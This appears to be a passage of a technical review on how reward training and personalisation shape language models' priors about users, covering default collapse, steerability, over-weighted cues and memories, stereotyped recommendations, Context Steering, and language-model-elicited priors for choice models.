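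Most failures were of the "can't" kind, and recognition declined along with steerability. The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. The default weakened badly in only one of the twelve runs, where it fell to 35%. Developers may therefore be able to keep a default and still restore a model's ability to depart from it.

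"Can't" probably overstates what the models had lost. The trained Llama passed the recognition test on only 11% of the questions, while random guessing would pass on about a quarter. This suggests that it usually picked the trained side's answer regardless of which side the prompt specified. It could have this habit and still be able to identify the other side's answer. When told to write from the opposing side, the same models averaged 5.1 on the seven-point scale, so their answers still leaned toward the requested side. The quick recovery is also easier to explain if the models never lost this ability. But Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer from one kind of prompt to the other.

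A smaller experiment also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability. On political questions from Pew surveys, training toward one group's views lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

### How reward optimisation sharpens a prior

The mathematics of RLHF explains why defaults collapse. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before this training, $\pi(y)$ the probability afterwards, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training maximises

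$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\frac1\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the second term penalises distance from the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. The derivative, $r(y)-\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)$, must therefore be the same for every response. Subtracting its value for $y_2$ from its value for $y_1$ gives

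$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\beta\,\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr).$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule in log odds, with the starting model as the prior and β times the reward gap as the evidence. If every response from perspective A has a reward at least Δ higher than every response from perspective B, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of at least $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

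A modest majority among the people providing preferences can therefore become near certainty in the trained model. Dierking and colleagues trained one reward model on labels that favoured deference to hierarchy on 75% of questions, and the median reward gap between the two answers was 0.23. Starting from even odds, a β of 10 makes the favoured answer ten times as likely as the other, or 91% probable. A β of 50 makes it almost 100,000 times as likely. With a 55% majority, the gap was only about 0.01, and a β of 50 makes the favoured answer 62% probable. In the actual RLHF runs at the highest β, default collapse was about the same with a 75% majority (93%) as with unanimous labels (92%), but lower with a 55% majority (70%).

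If reward training lowers the model's starting odds of loyalty for the traveller with the odd bookings from 1:9 to 1:90, two bookings bring the probability of loyalty to 35% instead of 84%, and a third brings it to 79%. Each further sevenfold reduction in the starting odds means that the model needs one more booking to reach the same probability. This over-shrinkage fades with more bookings if the training changes only the starting odds.

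But the formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why training on neutral prompts should weaken explicit instructions. Perhaps the training shifts the log odds by a similar amount for all prompts on the subject, much as activation steering does. An instruction that adds 5 to the log odds would then overcome an opposing shift of 2 but not one of 10. That would fit the DPO results, where gentle training collapsed the default but left most of the steerability intact. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring the shifts.

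### When rewards make a model more responsive

Reward training doesn't always favour the familiar answer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew the prior exactly. In one game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but a hammer does. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after $k$ failures with the key is

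$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^k},$$

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The base models chose the hammer with probabilities of 22% and 56%, almost exactly the correct posterior.

If π is the probability that the lock has changed, the hammer works with probability π and another try with the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π), so switching is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. After reward training, the models chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. They had moved toward the better action in both cases, even though most of the rewards overall came from using the key. Rewards encourage good choices but not calibrated probabilities, which could also explain why the post-trained models in the flight task became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

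But when the pretraining games seldom showed the switch, with players using the hammer in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reward training reduced the small probability that the base models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. It can't reward an action that the model never tries. The method compares groups of attempts at the same problem, and a run had an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of groups containing a success was about 35. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

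If assistants behave the same way, reward training would make them more responsive to common kinds of users and less responsive to rare ones, whose preferred answers the model almost never tries. This prediction extrapolates from tiny models, most with about 11 million parameters, in games with a clear winner.

### A target for the mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to optimise rewards while keeping minority views in the model's default responses. The developer chooses a pluralism target $q$, which specifies how often each perspective should appear in answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree. Training then maximises the usual objective minus a penalty, $\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the mix of perspectives that the model produces and a smaller $\eta$ makes the penalty stronger. They prove that the optimal solution differs from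 that of ordinary RLHF only in how often each perspective appears, so the relative probabilities of responses that express the same perspective do not change.

For two perspectives whose rewards differ by exactly Δ, their result is equivalent to

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=(1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}+\beta\Delta\right]+\alpha\log\frac{q(A)}{q(B)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta},$$

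where $p_0$ is the mix before training. This is shrinkage once more. The term in brackets is the log odds that ordinary RLHF would produce, and α is the weight on the target. With even starting odds, a reward gap of 0.23, a β of 50, an η of 1 and a target of 75%, the majority view appears 79% of the time, whereas ordinary RLHF would push it above 99.99%. However large β becomes, the share stays close to 79%, because the weight on the target rises along with the pressure.

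The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One language model checks whether a question involves the chosen dimension. If it does, a second model rates the position of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The program keeps a running count of recent ratings and gives extra reward to answers whose positions have appeared less often than the target specifies. In two runs, the researchers rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target distribution for another. The rewarded pole's probability rose from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. The mix of answers on the other dimension moved closer to its target but didn't reach it, with the divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67.

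The method matches the mix across all relevant questions together, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and always the other on the rest. Dierking and colleagues also haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability, which a user with an unusual preference needs.

### When a firm default is right

A varied default can be worse for users than always recommending the most popular option. Suppose 75% of travellers want the cheaper of two flights and the assistant knows nothing about the next traveller. Recommending the cheaper flight every time is right 75% of the time, while recommending each flight in proportion to its popularity is right only 62.5% of the time. Variety helps more if the assistant offers several options, or if it has to estimate how opinions are distributed.

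*SimBench* (2025) supports a similar distinction. It tested how well language models, including 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 data sets. Post-training improved the predictions on average. It helped most on questions where people largely agree, by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that all answers are equally common. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two answers is a split of roughly 75% to 25%. A statistical breakdown attributed a gain of 6.5 points to post-training's direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to less varied answers.

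Developers also want some defaults to resist users, such as refusing to help with violence. But a firm default can be useful and still be easy to override, as in the recipe example. The DPO runs at low β and the recognition training suggest that developers can often get both firm defaults and steerability, though they can't judge steerability from the default alone.

One-sided training is also an imperfect model of real post-training. Dierking and colleagues taught one value at a time, using only about 220 to 250 questions per dimension and three passes over them. Real post-training mixes many goals and usually includes a lot of instruction-following practice, which might prevent most of the loss. The experiments therefore show that one-sided training can destroy steerability, but not how much of the loss in released models it explains.

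### Reliance on context rises, then falls

More ordinary training data can have a similar effect. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets. During training, they gave the models passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one suggesting that the capital of France is Lyon, and measured how often the answers followed the passage. Llama followed the passage 30% of the time at first, rising to 60% early in training and then falling to about 35%. On a set of invented world events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began.

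Removing training examples about countries and capitals didn't prevent the decline on questions about capitals, and neither did keeping only the examples that came with a passage. Goyal and colleagues explain the decline by distinguishing examples whose passage contains information the model couldn't otherwise know from examples whose passage repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, the first kind causes most of the loss, so training strengthens the model's use of passages. Once the model handles those examples well, the second kind causes most of the remaining loss, which the model can reduce by relying on memory. They derived this pattern mathematically for a one-layer transformer, but remedies based on it helped only partly in full-sized models.

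Other work also points to the training examples. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that training on examples with supporting text makes models rely more on the text they receive and less on stored knowledge. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that fine-tuned models make less use of the user's text when it arrives in the chat format. They also found that instructions that depend on such text were rare in all three training sets they examined, and this scarcity may teach models to give users' words too little weight.

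The results on facts may not carry over fully to what users say about themselves, though. A model has some reason to resist a passage that says the capital of France is Lyon, since the passage is probably wrong. But a traveller who says she prefers slow flights is the best authority on her own preferences.

### Deployed models

Newer models follow explicit context much more reliably. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a single passage contradicted the models' training, four of the five models followed the passage in 94% to 100% of cases.

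*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, on dilemmas that set ten basic human values against one another. One dilemma, about a proposal for mass surveillance, set security against personal freedom. The models answered first with a neutral prompt, then from the viewpoint of someone on each side, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest from the viewpoint that favoured it, lowest from the opposing one, and in between with the neutral prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to put one value above everything else, that value ranked first in all 20 tests, even when it was power or pleasure, which both models otherwise ranked near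 the bottom.

Some values moved less than others. Every model's average judgment of personal freedom and of concern for all people stayed neutral or favourable when the prompt invited criticism, while the average for power and conformity stayed slightly negative even when the prompt invited praise. Developers may have deliberately trained in this resistance during post-training, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the models' base versions, so they can't show where it came from.

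These results suggest that current models have probably not lost steerability in general, at least when the prompt states the perspective outright. But the model has to infer the traveller's preference from two odd bookings before it can follow it. Sorensen and colleagues tested learning from examples, but their models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has published the same comparison for the base and post-trained versions of today's strongest models.

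## Single cues about a user that count for too much

An assistant can also under-shrink, which means giving its prior too little weight and building its answers around one remark, one stored memory or one sign of who the user is. Suppose 10% of its users are vegetarian, and a user asks for a lentil curry recipe, which vegetarians do three times as often as other people. The odds that this user is vegetarian rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the assistant treats everyone who asks for this recipe as a vegetarian from then on, it will be wrong about three in four of them.

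If there is a 25% chance that a user is vegetarian, suggesting a vegetarian dish once is the better choice when a meat recipe would bother a vegetarian more than three times as much as a vegetarian recipe would bother anyone else. A cautious action therefore doesn't prove that the assistant overestimates that chance.

The belief itself can go wrong in two ways. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), which models how learners judge cues, multiplies the log prior odds by a weight ρ:

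$$\log(\text{posterior odds})=\rho\,\log(\text{prior odds})+\log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

Giving the prior a weight ρ below 1 is what psychologists call base-rate neglect. In the example, a ρ of 0.5 gives a probability of 50%, and a ρ of 0 gives 75%. But an assistant that weighs the prior correctly would also reach 50% if it counted the request twice, and 75% if it counted it three times. A second, independent cue of the same strength would distinguish these errors. The correct probability would then be 50%, while halving the weight on the prior would give 75% and counting each cue twice would give 90%.

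### One test against Bayes' rule

To show that a cue counts for too much, a tester has to know how much it should count. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, calculated this from the models' own estimates. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to imagine a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that he (or, in half of the sessions, she) had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji applied Bayes' rule to each session's prior and likelihoods, and over 420 sessions per model, the results were close to the models' stated posteriors.

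The test hardly involves the prior, though. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery, so whoever had operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. Claude always answered 100% when it gave its likelihoods first. When it gave them last, its median answer was 95%, so it slightly underused the cue. The estimates also concerned strangers rather than users, and both models are now old.

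Most research on personalisation has no Bayesian baseline. It compares models' answers with and without a cue, or compares the answers to people's judgments of what is appropriate. These comparisons show that the cue has an effect, but not that the effect is too large, unless there is another way to determine how large it should be.

### Memories that turn up everywhere

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, for instance that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home, and another model classified the 143,616 claims they made about the users. On average, 41.6% of the claims went beyond the facts and simple inferences from them. Most of these had no basis, but a quarter (10.5% of all claims) relied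 on a stereotype, such as that the engineer has a modern, functional apartment. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went beyond the evidence in 35.1% of its claims.

These percentages can include correct guesses, because a claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the user's full profile. A model that has to describe a home it has no information about can only guess, and 57.8% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27.0% for gifts. The models clearly presented guesses as facts, but they may not have assigned those guesses too much probability, and the study had no Bayesian baseline to test this. When the models only had to list what they could infer about a user, at most 4.6% of the items were wrong, although they could leave out anything doubtful.

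Guesses do more damage once an assistant stores them. If it saves "vegetarian" based on a 25% guess, it will later read that guess as a fact. In a pilot with two users, GPT-5.5 had saved an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation and hardly ever removed one. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the growth is unsurprising, but the message about the visit did cast doubt on the entry.

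*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use memories about a user when they are irrelevant. In one example, a user who loves cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it. The baseline was the same model without memory, not a Bayesian reasoner. Still, a love of cooking is no evidence about web protocols, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the memory should not change the content of the answer, though a cooking analogy might do no harm.

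The same argument applies to questions with one right answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a user profile with attributes such as age, profession and health. In the models they tested on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, the profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. Even this small effect is too large, because the right answer to such questions is the same for every user.

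A user profile can greatly change a model's advice. Without a profile, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the options that Wang and colleagues had labelled as useful to a particular user. With the profile, it mentioned 34.2%. This suggests that the model ruled out too many options, although a shorter, more focused list would also lower the score. In another test, on questions that called for a neutral view, reversing the user's stated preference reversed 94.8% of the answers. The preference plainly determined those answers, but without a Bayesian baseline the figure doesn't show how much it should have influenced them.

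Real conversations have similar effects. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of context from 38 people. Memory profiles caused the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study compared answers with and without context and had no Bayesian baseline. However, some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic and not about the user, so that part of the effect can't be an inference about what the user wants.

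### Stated identities, names and dialects

Signs of identity are harder to judge, because groups do differ in their average tastes. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations for four American racial groups, whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. The effect was highly statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared recommendations across identities and didn't measure what members of each group want, so it doesn't show that the effect was too large.

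The models also did not disclose that identity had influenced their recommendations. In Vitali and Banaji's study, models condemned a hypothetical person who had made the same kind of estimate they had. Asking a model whether it makes such inferences, or approves of them, is therefore a poor way to find out whether it makes them.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared different ways of conveying the same identity, including names, conversation history and explicit statements. Highly explicit cues biased the answers more than implicit ones, and the differences between groups depended on the cue. The study had no Bayesian baseline, so again it shows that the cues affected the answers, but not that they affected them too much. A correct reasoner would also respond more to an explicit statement than to a name, since a name leaves some doubt about the group, and someone who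 mentions their background in a request may want the assistant to use it.

Names are a common source of such guesses. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews research in which models tied names to cultures, with especially strong biases toward Korea, India and Russia. This evidence, too, doesn't include a calculation of how much a name should count. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) is about markers of identity in how people write. If a factual answer changes with the user's dialect, we can tell that the effect is too large without a Bayesian baseline, because the correct answer, like the answer to a sum, doesn't depend on who asks.

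Users' statements about their own identity offer another way to check whether models give a cue too much weight. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used templated conversations that combined demographic groups with topics stereotypically linked to them. It examined the models' internal representations of the user and found that the models inferred demographic attributes from the stereotyped topics. The study had no Bayesian baseline, so this finding shows that the topics had an effect, but not that the effect was too large. For some groups, however, the stereotyped guess persisted even after the user had claimed a different identity. People seldom misstate their own background, so a topic should hardly count against what they say about it.

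### Group priors and population priors

Suppose a user mentions belonging to a group in which 25% of people are vegetarian, and the assistant puts the probability that the user is vegetarian at 75%. It may be neglecting the 10% base rate, or it may have learned from its training text that most of the group is vegetarian. Its response to other cues would show which explanation is right. An assistant that neglects the base rate should also estimate 75% after the request for lentil curry, while one that only has an exaggerated view of the group should correctly estimate 25%.

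The exaggerated view is also a prior, but about a group instead of the whole population. An estimate can therefore shrink too little toward the population prior and too much toward the group prior. Suppose that travellers in general have an average taste for cheap, quick flights of 0.8, business travellers have an average of 0, and one business traveller's four choices average 1.0. With the noise and spread from the earlier flight example, $B$ is 0.5 and the correct estimate is 0.5. An assistant that treats business travellers as nearly all alike, with a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.25, estimates 0.17. The label "business traveller" has pulled this estimate too far below the population's 0.8, and the person's own choices have raised it too little above the group's 0.

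The remedies differ as well. Telling the assistant to rely more on its prior would help if it neglects base rates, but would make its estimate about the business traveller worse.

There is some evidence for both explanations. In the biochemistry experiments, the first results seemed to overwrite most of the models' priors, which resembles base-rate neglect. The priors that Cheng and colleagues recovered from BBQ leaned toward stereotypes by different amounts for different subjects, which is consistent with learned links to groups. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models also make some use of individual facts that contradict a stereotype. Stereotypes made up 12.7% of the claims about users who fit the usual image of their occupation, but 7.6% of the claims about users who didn't, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights.

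### Context Steering

If a cue has the wrong weight, a developer can try to change the weight directly. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run a model twice at every word, once with the information about the user and once without it. The difference between the two sets of log probabilities measures the influence of that information. They multiply this difference by a chosen factor λ and add it to the ordinary prediction. For two candidate words $a$ and $b$ and a context $C$, the result is

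$$\log\frac{P_\lambda(a)}{P_\lambda(b)}=\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+(1+\lambda)\left[\log\frac{P(a\mid C)}{P(b\mid C)}-\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\right].$$

The first term is the log odds without the context, which act as the prior. The bracket is the log likelihood ratio that the model attributes to the context, so $1+\lambda$ is the weight on the evidence. (A summary formula in the paper has λ as the exponent, but the method's definition implies $1+\lambda$.)

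Suppose an assistant is about to write either "tofu" or "chicken" in a recipe. The user's earlier request for lentil curry raises the probability of "tofu" from 10% to 25%.

| λ | Weight on the context | Probability of "tofu" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 (ordinary prompting) | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 90% |

Changing λ directly adjusts the model's choice of words, not its beliefs about the user. The setting λ = 0 may not be the right one, since the model may already give the context too much or too little weight.

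He et al. had 15 people rate 70 film descriptions that Llama-2-7B-chat had tailored to a user's favourite genre. Raters found the descriptions more personalised at higher values of λ (rank correlation 0.67), but they did not judge whether the descriptions were better. Many of the pairings of film and genre were deliberately odd. At the highest λ, the model told a fan of comedies that *Blade Runner 2049* had dry wit and campy humour.

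In a more revealing experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, the model had to paraphrase a tweet in a user's style, with more than twenty of the user's earlier tweets as context. The researchers scored the paraphrase's overlap with the tweet the user had written. The score was 0.40 without the earlier tweets, 0.39 with them under ordinary prompting, and 0.42 at λ = −0.5, which halves their weight. He and colleagues think that the old tweets contained a lot of irrelevant material. The differences are small, but the experiment compared the model's output with what the user really did, which most of the personalisation studies don't do. A developer could choose λ in the same way for other tasks, and a best value below zero would mean that the model gives the context too much weight.

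Increasing λ can also reveal links that don't show up in ordinary answers. At λ = 3, the model explained Newton's second law to a white user using the example of a toy car, and to a Black user using the example of a police officer running toward them. At λ = 0, neither explanation used such an example. This is one pair of answers from an old model, so it shows that the link exists but not how often it matters.

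The method also runs in reverse. Given a finished text $X$, the posterior for λ, starting from equal probabilities, is

$$P(\lambda\mid X,C)=\frac{P_\lambda(X\mid C)}{\int P_{\lambda'}(X\mid C)\,d\lambda'}.$$

If the only possible values were −1, 0, 1 and 2, the word "tofu" would give them probabilities of 6%, 16%, 31% and 47%. A whole text can provide much more evidence than one word. In practice, He and colleagues contrast two opposite contexts, because a single context also makes every text on its subject more likely. They used the method to measure how strongly statements lean toward vegetarianism and how hateful tweets are. For the tweets, the inferred values agreed better with three expert raters than scores obtained by asking a language model directly did. The method infers how strongly a text expresses an idea, which may differ from how strongly its writer holds it.

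### When to ignore a cue and when to ask

Even a preference the assistant knows for certain may not suit the task. In *BenchPreS* by Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), ten models wrote formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each message, keeping only clear cases. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable preferences. The table shows the results for four of the models when prompted to use only preferences that fit.

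| | Unsuitable preferences used | After the instruction | Suitable preferences used | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

The benchmark has no Bayesian baseline, but the human labels show that the preferences had too much influence on these messages. The models had accurate information about the users' tastes but applied them where they weren't relevant, so the cause wasn't under-shrinkage. An instruction corrected much of the error.

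A request can itself be evidence that a preference doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fan of strongly rhythmic music who asks for audio to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore a stored preference, people recognised this 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The standard is again human judgment, not a Bayesian calculation.

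Their remedy uses Bayes' rule to combine the probability of an intent given the memory with the probability that a user with that intent would phrase the request this way. Suppose the memory makes it 80% likely that a user wants rhythmic music. If people who want rhythmic music ask for help falling asleep 1% of the time, and people who want calm music do so 30% of the time, then a request for help falling asleep lowers the probability of rhythmic music to 12%. The actual system adds up rankings instead of multiplying probabilities, so it loses information about how strong the evidence is. Still, on failures from a commercial assistant, it raised accuracy in judging individual preferences from 55% to 83%.

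Asking the user would settle many of these cases, but the benchmarks score answers and don't measure how much people mind being asked. As with ambiguous instructions, an overconfident assistant will ask too rarely. Suppose a meat recipe causes a vegetarian 4 units of annoyance and an unwanted vegetarian recipe causes anyone else 1. If there is a 25% chance that the user is vegetarian, the expected annoyance is 0.75 for the vegetarian recipe and 1 for the meat recipe, so a question is worth asking if it causes less than 0.75. An assistant that overrates the cue and puts the chance at 75% would expect the vegetarian recipe to cause only 0.25, so it would skip any question that causes between 0.25 and 0.75, even though asking would be better for the user.

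An answer about diet also stays useful for many later recipes, so the effort of asking and answering is spread across them. Asking which foods users avoid is less intrusive and more direct than asking about their religion or ethnicity, which may offend them and still leaves the assistant guessing what they eat.

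## Language models as explicit priors for a new user's choices

When a language model does all the inference about a user itself, nobody can see how heavily the result depends on its prior expectations. A developer can instead have the model output those expectations as numbers before the user has chosen anything, then use an ordinary statistical program to update them by Bayes' rule after each choice. This lets a tester examine the prior and the updating separately.

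### Tastes as numbers

The statistical program needs a formula that connects wants to choices. In a discrete choice model, person $i$ gives option $j$ the utility $w_i\cdot x_j+\varepsilon_j$, where $x_j$ lists the option's features, such as price and duration, $w_i$ holds the person's tastes for those features, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise. The person picks the option with the highest utility. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing option $j$ is proportional to $e^{w_i\cdot x_j}$. This is the earlier formula with the rationality number β absorbed into the tastes. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every taste, so we can't use the model to distinguish a careful traveller with mild tastes from a careless one with strong tastes.

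Few people make enough choices to pin down their own $w_i$. Hierarchical Bayes, the standard remedy in marketing research, assumes that tastes follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, estimates both from everybody's choices, and uses them as the prior for each person. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the resulting estimate for numerical outcomes with noise variance $\sigma^2$:

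$$\bar w_i=(I-B_i)\,\hat w_i+B_i\,\mu,\qquad B_i=\left(I+\frac{\Sigma X_i^\top X_i}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the estimate from the person's own data, and $X_i$ contains the corresponding features. The formula is only approximate for real choices. $B_i$ is the matrix version of the shrinkage weight $B$, so evidence about one taste can also change the estimate of another.

Suppose that the tastes for low prices and for short flights each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 across travellers. Let $X_i^\top X_i/\sigma^2$ be diagonal, with entries 4 for price and 1 for duration. One traveller's data alone put the taste for low prices one unit above the population mean and the taste for short flights at the mean. Combining these data with the prior gives estimates of 0.78 and 0.22 above the mean. The second estimate rises because travellers who like low prices also tend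 to like short flights. With no correlation, the estimates would be 0.80 and 0.

### A pretrained network against hierarchical Bayes

Hierarchical Bayes has to learn its prior from the population being studied. Liu and Zhang compared it with TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, just as the networks that estimate Poisson rates were trained on synthetic data. Both methods used all the shoppers' earlier purchases to predict the last three yogurt purchases of each of 98 shoppers, who chose among four brands. The table shows how often the brand each method rated most likely was the one the shopper bought.

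| Purchases per shopper | Shoppers | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN | Older TabPFN, fine-tuned on these shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7% | 79.8% | 72.7% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| More than 40 | 13 | 94.9% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| All | 98 | 74.5% | 77.2% | 76.9% |

TabPFN leads overall by eight purchases out of 294. This version of TabPFN is also the best of 37, judged on those same purchases, and five shoppers account for about 91% of its lead in log-likelihood. The two methods are therefore roughly equal on these data.

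Liu and Zhang think TabPFN gains in the middle rows because the normal prior distorts hierarchical Bayes's estimates for atypical shoppers, but this is doubtful because two versions of hierarchical Bayes with more flexible priors did slightly worse than the normal one. A version of TabPFN given only one shopper's purchases at a time had the same log-likelihood as hierarchical Bayes, so in this case a generic prior from artificial data was as good as one fitted to the population. Fine-tuning on the population helped most for shoppers with the shortest histories, whose estimates depend most on the prior. But nobody can read $\mu$ or $\Sigma$ out of TabPFN's weights, so its prior is as hidden as a language model's.

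### From a description to a prior

*Agentic-Priors* has a language model write down the prior. The method elicits amounts of money because utility has no natural unit, so asking for $w_i$ directly would not work. One data set comes from a survey on Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train in Switzerland. The prompt describes a traveller, for example a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. The model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take an ordinary train or a car instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were identical.

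A program turns the answers into tastes. Leaving aside the preference for one kind of transport, the utility of a trip that costs $c$ francs and takes $h$ hours is

$$-\frac{c+v\,h}{s},$$

where $v$ is the stated value of an hour and $s$ is the standard deviation of cost across the options in the survey. Suppose $s$ is 40 francs, the train costs 50 and takes two hours, and Swissmetro costs 70 and takes one. At 30 francs an hour, the two trips come to 110 and 100 francs, a utility gap of 0.25, and the traveller takes Swissmetro with a probability of 56%. At 60 francs an hour the gap is 1 and the probability is 73%. If both values of $v$ seemed equally likely beforehand and the traveller takes the train, the probability of the lower value rises to 62%. The real program does the same over a continuous range of tastes.

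The prior also needs a spread. The researchers tried estimating it from the plausible range the model gave for each quantity, and separately from the variation among eight repeated answers. Neither method worked as well as using a standard deviation of 1 for every taste, a value they had chosen using 100 other Swissmetro travellers and kept for all the data sets.

| Source of the spread, Swissmetro | Accuracy, no choices | Accuracy, six choices | Log loss, no choices | Log loss, six choices |
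|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges stated by the model | 66.5% | 70.1% | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Variation among eight answers | 70.1% | 72.1% | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times as wide | 54.7% | 72.8% | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Fixed at 1 | 62.5% | 72.4% | 0.853 | 0.624 |

With the ranges the model stated, observing six choices hardly lowered the log loss. Judged by what people chose, those ranges were too narrow, so the estimates shrank too far toward the prior mean. The model may have misunderstood the question, though, and given a range for the typical commuter of this kind instead of one that covers most such commuters.

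### Is the prior or the updating at fault?

The main experiment used seven data sets with 100 test users each. The London survey recorded real trips, while all the other surveys asked about hypothetical choices. The language model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The table gives each method's accuracy before it received any of a user's choices. Every method except the first received a description of the user.

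| Accuracy with no choices | Zero-centred prior | AutoElicit | Direct prediction by the model | Prior from the model | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 45.7% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 51.5% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.7% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 41.1% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
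| Beer | 35.1% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.7% | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

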